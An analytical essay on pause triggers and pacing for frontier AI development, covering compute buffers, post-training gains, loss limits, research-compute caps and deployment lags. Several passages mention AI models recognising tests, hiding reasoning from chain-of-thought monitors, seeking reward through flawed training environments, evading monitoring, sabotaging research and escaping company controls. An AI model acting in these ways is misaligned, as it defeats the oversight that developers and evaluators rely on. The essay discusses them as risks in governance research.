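The last row looks so extreme because doubling the pace squares the yearly factor. Nobody has measured growth that fast, but it follows from Anthropic's definition if a normal year's progress really requires a 27-fold rise.

### Time to stop and time to prepare

Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs another month to finish testing and reach a decision, as Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed. Over those four months, effective compute grows 2.1-fold at the ninefold yearly rate, threefold at the 27-fold rate and 4.3-fold at the 81-fold rate. A sixfold buffer covers all three and leaves a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 for the elicitation gap and the forecast error. At the 729-fold rate, effective compute grows ninefold in four months, so the model passes the threshold before the developer reaches a decision.

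Compute can grow faster within a single training run than yearly averages suggest. A run that keeps its chips equally busy throughout uses the same amount of compute each day. If it takes 100 days and reaches the capability threshold on the last day, it reaches a sixth of the threshold compute on day 17. A developer that tested just before then, and again after a fourfold increase in compute, would run the second test on day 67, 33 days before the threshold. In this worst case under Anthropic's first policy, a month of testing and deciding would just fit, with almost no margin for abilities the tests had missed.

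Halting a training run is quick compared with building safeguards. Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. The work may have needed less time, because no model had required the safeguards sooner. But a developer that kept training for 20 months while it prepared would need a buffer of about 39-fold at the ninefold annual rate.

The next set of safeguards could take longer. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, the level on the think tank RAND's scale that protects against most operations by the most capable state hackers. It plans "moonshot" research projects to reach that level. Outside checks also take time. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them, and METR's investigation of the company's research took eleven weeks.

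According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. Six weeks of growth is a factor of 1.3 at the ninefold rate and 1.7 at the 81-fold rate. The delay therefore adds about as much margin as the first policy left after a fourfold step.

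### Gains after pretraining

The main early evidence on post-training comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better, and having it produce many answers and choose the best. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

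A fivefold gain uses up most of a sixfold buffer (0.70 of its 0.78 orders of magnitude), and a twentyfold gain exceeds it. These were rough estimates from published results, though, and each applied to particular tasks. A technique that helps with maths may do little for hacking, and the gains from two techniques that fix the same weakness don't multiply.

OpenAI's reasoning models provide a newer estimate. o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but they scored 15.5 and 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The estimate assumes that the frontier gains 16.6 points in a normal year, the rate used earlier, and that this gain requires a ninefold rise in effective compute. On those assumptions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to about an eightfold rise in effective compute, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to about an eighteenfold rise.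 The same calculation gives about fourfold for the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses are also equal.

On Ho and colleagues' own scale, o3's gain over GPT-4o is also equivalent to about sixteen months of progress. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, a gap of 0.74 units, when the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The agreement is only a weak check, because the two scales rely on similar benchmarks. Both are also weighted towards maths and programming, so a biological ability might have gained less.

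A developer can apply the techniques it knows about before testing a model, so that the test results include their gains. The buffer then has to cover gains from techniques the testers left out and from those discovered later. Anthropic now tries to match the testers' effort to the effort it expects from attackers, instead of setting it at about 1% of the training compute. The new target is more relevant to the risk, but Anthropic has to guess how much effort attackers will make.

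### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better without further training if it uses more computation for each answer. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examined OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. The best score rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 within a few months. But the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as the cheapest version of o1, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the test.

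Scores on such tests tend to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in the computation used to run the model, at least for scores between about 20% and 80%. A tester who uses a hundredth of the computation an attacker will use therefore misses two of these gains in score. The extra computation changes neither pretraining loss nor training compute, so a buffer measured in those units can't account for the difference.

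High cost gives some protection at first, because few attackers can pay thousands of dollars for each attempt. Forethought estimated that the cost of a given result fell about fourfold a year. At that rate, o3's result would become a thousand times cheaper in about five years. The cost actually fell much faster. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle, about 390 times less than o3 had cost a year earlier.

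Developers can use this to get some warning. If they test a model with far more computation than customers normally use, they may see an ability a year or so before it becomes cheap to use. The tests cost money, and the method only works for abilities that improve with longer thinking or repeated attempts.

### Better methods and smaller runs

A trigger based on raw training compute now misses most of the progress. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under the limit of 10²⁶ operations, even though that limit includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. He expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, although it would still need a lot of compute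 for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. Nearly two years before Kaplan's disclosure, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws around the world were based on the assumption that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

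A trigger based on effective compute avoids this problem only if someone can estimate how much more efficient the new methods are. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a company might do this. Suppose the company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its scaling curve for last year's methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the model's performance. The new methods are then about 3.3 times as efficient.

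Whether the buffers are large enough depends on scale, because some methods help large models more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A developer that measured the gain only in small runs and then tripled its training compute would expect effective compute to grow 3.3-fold. That is less than the step at which Anthropic's first policy required a test. Effective compute would actually grow twelvefold, twice the sixfold buffer. Measuring the new method at several scales would reduce the error, because the developer could see the gain grow with scale.

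Anthropic's next large model could involve a step of about that size. In the same comment thread, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, that the model Anthropic has delayed will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, and that methods new in 2026 add roughly another factor of three. Combined, the larger run and the new methods would mean fifteenfold growth between two large pretraining runs. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has trained other models in between. Still, a developer planning such a run could stay within a sixfold buffer only by testing several times before the run ended.

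Kaplan expects that if a cap applied only to pretraining loss, developers would train smaller base models and add much more reinforcement learning. More of the progress would then come from reinforcement learning, which the buffer doesn't measure.

### From a buffer in compute to a buffer in ability

A sixfold buffer in effective compute protects against danger only if a sixfold rise produces a known gain in ability. Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough conversion. They found that a model's time horizon grows exponentially with its capability, C, on their scale:

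**time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and capability rises by 0.55 units, then a sixfold rise in effective compute adds 0.45 units and makes the time horizon 5.2 times as long. A developer with a capability threshold at 167 hours would set its trigger at 32 hours. But if the same year's progress took 27-fold growth, a sixfold rise would add only 0.30 units and make the horizon three times as long, so the developer would set its trigger at 56 hours. A sixfold buffer therefore covers a much larger gain in capability in the first case than in the second.

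Under the higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the buffer therefore runs out sooner in calendar time, because each factor of effective compute brings less progress. A developer that stated its buffer as a time horizon or an index score would avoid this conversion, but it would have to forecast how fast that measure rises. Even before the recent acceleration, Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the yearly gain ran from 0.45 to 0.67 units, so a buffer of 0.45 units could have lasted from eight months to a year.

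The distance to a threshold can also look larger than it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet. A developer that defined a dangerous ability by success on such a benchmark would tend to overestimate how far its models were from the threshold.

### Are gains gradual enough for any buffer?

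How well a buffer can work also depends on how large a single gain can be. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the effects of AI would build up gradually, meaning that the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He reasoned that because many people are trying to profit from every improvement, someone will build an AI with a large effect before anyone builds a slightly better one with an enormous effect.

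Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the first scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He thought developers could test for dangerous abilities, especially with fine-tuning, well enough to make further scaling depend on the results. His defence holds only if gains are gradual in roughly Christiano's sense, at least from one test to the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect some gains to exceed any practical buffer. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that capability gains will probably be fast and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that safety measures rely on. In an essay the same year, Soares described a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's abilities begin to carry over to many new areas at once, but whatever kept its behaviour safe does not.

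Human evolution is a standard example in this dispute. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans developed science and technology. If AI made a comparable leap, a developer that tested at every fourfold increase could find that its AI had gone from the equivalent of a chimpanzee to the equivalent of a human between two tests. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, so they were far worse at it than their brain size allowed. Developers do work on useful skills at every step, which leaves less room for a sudden gain.

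That answer is convincing for programming or mathematics, which companies work hard to improve. It is weaker for a dangerous ability that nobody is trying to build, such as escaping a company's controls. Developers may leave such an ability undeveloped for several generations of models, as evolution did with technology in chimpanzees, and it could then appear quickly once the underlying general skills are strong enough.

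The record for general ability mostly supports Christiano. Claude Mythos Preview, the best-documented surprise, was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. If a normal year of progress took ninefold growth in effective compute, the surprise was equivalent to about 2.6-fold growth. That fits within a sixfold buffer, but not within the factor of 1.5 left after a fourfold step. The speed-ups that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI and Anthropic were also single changes of slope, with fairly steady progress before and after.

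Anthropic's unreleased models are a harder test. 机器之心 reports that the company's internal models from August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. This gain of 10.5 points in about three months would have taken more than nine months on the old trend. By the same conversion, it corresponds to a factor of about 5.5. A developer that tested in August and next tested in November would have used nearly its whole sixfold buffer, even though no single model made a huge leap. Errors of a few points in the scores could change this result considerably.

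The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares is probably the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which exceeded a sixfold buffer while pretraining loss stayed the same. But seven months passed between those two releases, and OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 in September 2024. On the public index, capability seems to have started rising faster rather than jumping all at once. Researchers have found abrupt changes inside small models, which show that single skills can jump, but they don't show that many skills jump together.

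None of this refutes Yudkowsky or Soares, because they are mainly describing systems more capable than today's. They could expect the same steady record until shortly before a sharp change. That makes their view hard to test in advance, and a long run of successful forecasts less reassuring than it seems.

Progress can also exceed a buffer without a sudden jump if it keeps accelerating. Cotra argues that faster research could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

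Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs**

If r is above 1, each doubling of research inputs more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, better AI means more research input, so progress keeps speeding up even with the same hardware. If r is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress. Davidson thinks companies could publish the data needed to estimate r properly. Until they do, a developer can't rule out that its growth rate will rise while the buffer is running down.

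### The cost of a larger buffer

A developer could respond to all this by making the buffer much larger. The size it needs depends mostly on how much its tests miss:

| Term | Modest assumptions | Demanding assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Growth over four months of testing and deciding | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Elicitation gap | 5 | 20 |
| Forecast error | 1.5 | 2.6 |
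| Buffer needed | 16-fold | 225-fold |
| Time from trigger to threshold | 15 months | 15 months |

The elicitation gaps are the values Davidson, Denain and colleagues found for typical and especially strong techniques, and the larger forecast error is the one for Mythos Preview. The two lead times happen to match because the larger buffer runs down twice as fast. If its tests missed nothing, the developer would need only a threefold buffer under the modest assumptions and an elevenfold buffer under the demanding ones. Better elicitation therefore shrinks the required buffer more than better forecasting does.

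Fifteen months is a long time to stop before a danger appears. If the best models of December 2026 had just reached a capability threshold, the trigger would have fired in about September 2025, when the leading model had a time horizon of a little over two hours. The developer would have had to give up more than a year of revenue and research while its rivals continued, without being able to show anyone a dangerous model.

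Acceleration also shortens a large buffer proportionally more than a small one, because the pace has more time to increase. Suppose growth starts at 81-fold a year and the pace doubles every six months. A sixfold buffer then lasts 3.9 months, instead of 4.9 at a constant pace, and a 225-fold buffer lasts less than nine months instead of fifteen.

Anthropic has already decided that one of its triggers was too cautious. It had first required the ASL-3 safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this level did not call for those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. That may well have been correct. But a developer that wanted to avoid a pause could give the same explanation for moving a trigger that was in the right place, and the further the trigger is from the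 danger, the less evidence anyone has to argue against moving it.

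## Could a pause trigger rely less on prediction?

Several proposals from late 2026 would slow or stop AI development without anyone having to predict when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability. Their supporters call this "pacing". Most of the proposals still require a judgement about where to set a limit, and all require a way to check that companies comply.

The idea became prominent in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a mechanism before the end of November.

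### A common limit on loss

Pachocki proposed "common limits" in the post that released OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out.

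Pachocki doesn't know which transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects that, in the same range, the main methods of auditing a model's alignment will get worse and models will get better at recognising tests. A limit on loss would therefore remove the need for the hardest forecast, which is when an ability nobody has thought of will appear. Developers can also predict their own loss well before a large training run, so they would know in advance whether the run would cross the limit.

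Someone still has to decide where to stop, and Pachocki's range comes from extrapolating recent progress. A limit at 0.70 would come too late if something dangerous appears at 0.72. There is also little time to agree on a limit. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model already had a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace METR measured for 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the pace before 2026.

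One practical objection is that companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Anthropic's strongest internal model has a loss of 0.225 on Anthropic's own test data, so a limit of 0.70 would not be meaningful for that model without a conversion. Three OpenAI employees replied that their company had not made a specific proposal and that the conversion was not hard.

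They seem to be right about the adjustment. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes a simple method, which multiplies each model's loss per token by the number of tokens to get a total for the whole text. For models A and B, the comparison then becomes

**adjusted loss of B = loss of B × (tokens used by B / tokens used by A)**

Suppose A cuts a text into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.73 per token, while B cuts it into 1,500 tokens and has a loss of 0.50 per token. B's adjusted loss is 0.75, so B is slightly worse at predicting the text, although its unadjusted loss is much lower. The companies would also have to use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared dataset.

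Gaming is harder to prevent. Kaplan thinks developers could raise a model's measured loss without weakening the finished product, according to 机器之心's account of his reply to Pachocki. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or lying about it.

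A company could even break the link between loss and ability without meaning to. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have a higher loss if its confidence has risen faster than its accuracy. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two options. One is right 60% of the time and always puts 60% probability on its choice, which gives a loss of 0.67. The other is right 80% of the time but always puts 99% on its choice, which gives a loss of 0.93. A rule that pauses training when loss falls to a set level would stop the less accurate model first.

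Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read a company's training code and datasets, and train a suspicious model a little further to check for hidden abilities. But they concede it may be unclear what counts as manipulation. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and the model's loss on single tokens would then be a worse measure of its ability.

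### What a limit on loss leaves out

Any limit on pretraining loss also fails to cover gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. If Ivanov's results for open-weight models also hold for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, leaving it at 35% to 75% of its current speed. Halving the pace would double the lead time from any given buffer, and Ivanov notes that this might even be the right amount of slowing. But he doubts that the estimate would hold once post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve a model.

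More worryingly, Kaplan argues that a cap could make AI less safe by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. A flaw in even one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what its developer intended. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

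As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated alignment audit of four Claude models that were post-trained in the same batch. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with larger and stronger base models did better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests. The audit also did not compare a small base model given extreme amounts of reinforcement learning with a large one given less, which is the choice a cap would create.

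OpenAI fears the opposite, that stronger base models will do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening to some extent, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and thinks capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unlimited would be riskier overall.

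A limit could also create an overhang of unused progress that companies can apply quickly once the limit ends. If effective compute grew ninefold during a year-long limit, a company could afterwards use all of that growth in one run, exceeding a sixfold buffer. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, worries that China could steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

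Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good. The companies could also raise the limit gradually or keep it in place. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, and this proposal would create a slightly smaller one than a cap on general capability would, because post-training would continue. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

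Overall, they think the limit would help, but less than other designs. They were judging a simple version, in which companies would not train models with lower loss for at least the next few months. It would need a reasonable third party as referee, and Pachocki doesn't name one. They don't think an uncertain stopping point is a serious problem, because they want development to slow down now in any case.

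The milestone for lifting the limit may be harder to define than the limit itself. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. If that is right, developers would have to either wait indefinitely or resume on weak evidence.

### Several measures and outside evaluators

On 30 November, thezvi complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete measure. Four days later, Kaplan named several. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a broad index such as the ECI, measured after post-training. He would also track internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans still are in that research.

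With this approach, developers would depend less on predicting what post-training will add, because the index measures the finished model. But the company would already have the more capable model by the time it measured the gain. Developers would also have to decide what to do when the measures disagree, as loss and the capability indices did for OpenAI in 2026.

Kaplan's proposal relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and track figures such as the share of research done by AI and how the company divides its compute. They could also test the strongest internal models,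 which outsiders otherwise hear about late or not at all.

Evaluators with such access can make it harder for a company to hide that it has crossed a threshold, but METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that they may still disagree about whether it has. Even with the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

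### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute doesn't require any measurement of capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that it may use to make its models more capable, including through training, experiments, generating data, and AI agents that help with any of these. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way before the cap, then moves most of that share to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

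Nobody would have to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, but choosing the size of the cap would require forecasting how much it will slow research. The formula Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration gives a rough estimate. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total leaves 23% of the original amount. If research labour stays the same, software progress continues at about 52% (0.23^0.45) of its old pace. If AI agents do all the research and the company has to cut their number in proportion to compute, the pace falls to 23%.

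The effect also fades because the cap is a share of a growing total. If the company's total compute triples each year, its research compute returns to its old level after about 16 months. Larsen and Dean say the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Checking that companies stay under the cap would take detailed records. Each company would log everything that runs on its chips and use both AI and human reviewers to classify it as capability research or something else. It could publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else. An independent auditor would check them.

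Companies could still rent computers elsewhere or pass off capability research as safety work. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could use 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

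Where the freed compute goes also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In Gan's economic model, moving more compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that early safety research might bring most of the benefit even without a slowdown, though the result depends on how productive Gan assumes that research to be.

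### Delays before a new model does research

Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to predict which one will cross a threshold. It also gives evaluators time to test the model before it can speed up the next round of research. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so 14 days would barely be enough. The longer period would also cover the month that Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for testing and deciding.

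The wait would slow progress only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate its effect. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would total 84 days.

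A longer lag would have a larger effect. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the models doing the research would have time horizons less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models. A lag like this would also delay any model's chance to sabotage research or secretly shape its successor.

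A freeze instead forbids using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. Like an ordinary pause trigger, it requires someone to judge the capability level at which the danger begins. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps about as highly as lags and freezes, or slightly higher. It favours a combination, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting effects.

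Even a waiting period needs some check on compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

### Smaller steps between tested models

Developers could also test models at smaller intervals, so that any forecast has to cover only a small increase in effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, testing at each doubling of effective compute leaves a factor of three for testing time and mistakes, compared with the factor of 1.5 left by Anthropic's fourfold steps.

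Relying less on prediction would require more frequent testing. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it doubles about six times a year. A developer that stopped for a month at each doubling to test and decide would spend half the year waiting. That would slow development considerably, which supporters of pacing might see as an advantage.

Small steps in compute don't guarantee small steps in ability, as the gain from GPT-4o to o1 showed, so a developer would need to limit both. It could use a loss forecast to plan a base model only slightly better than the last one, then save and test snapshots during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's latest step was large by this standard. Its unreleased November model had a loss 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, more than a year's progress at the rate before 2026.

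This approach relies on gains being gradual within each step. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about sharp changes, a dangerous jump could happen even within a small step. Testing snapshots would reveal it soon afterwards, but the developer would already have the dangerous model.

### Presuming that a threshold has been crossed

Another option is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, as OpenAI does and as Anthropic's 2024 policy required. This creates a buffer, because the rule applies earlier when measurements are more uncertain. For example, METR's central estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its interval reached up to 66 hours. With a capability threshold at 60 hours, a strict version of the rule would already have applied to that model, even though the central estimate was 2.3 doublings below the threshold, or more than eight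 months of progress at the most recent rate.

Nobody has to choose the size of this buffer, and it grows when the tests become less reliable. But METR's interval doesn't cover all the gains that better tools or further training might bring, so the developer still has to predict those, as well as how much the model will improve before the next test. A presumption also covers only the abilities that someone has thought to list, whereas a limit on loss would cover unknown ones too.

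Once the tests run out of hard tasks, the presumption applies to every new model, and developers need another way to argue that it is safe to continue. Lifland and colleagues' most ambitious option is for outside assessors to judge each company's arguments and for the government to set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year. They consider this the ideal system if it is well run, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it would take longer to prepare, and its subjective assessments would make it more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

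Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. An immediate pause needs no capability forecast, but Lifland and Amodei's disagreement about it depends on other predictions. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China would last.

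### Limits on pace in law

Amodei's waiting period is one of five principles he wants lawmakers to adopt. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

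A limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow would spare regulators from predicting when a particular ability will appear. They would still have to decide what rate is safe and measure progress accurately. Suppose the law allowed seven points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), half the recent rate. That is less than two points a quarter, but Epoch's uncertainty interval for the leading model of late 2025 was almost seven points wide. Regulators could probably enforce such a limit over a year or more, using results from several models, but not from one quarter to the next.

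The limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher on the company's index than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap is about half a year of progress at Anthropic's old rate, and a regulator that tested only released models would have missed it.
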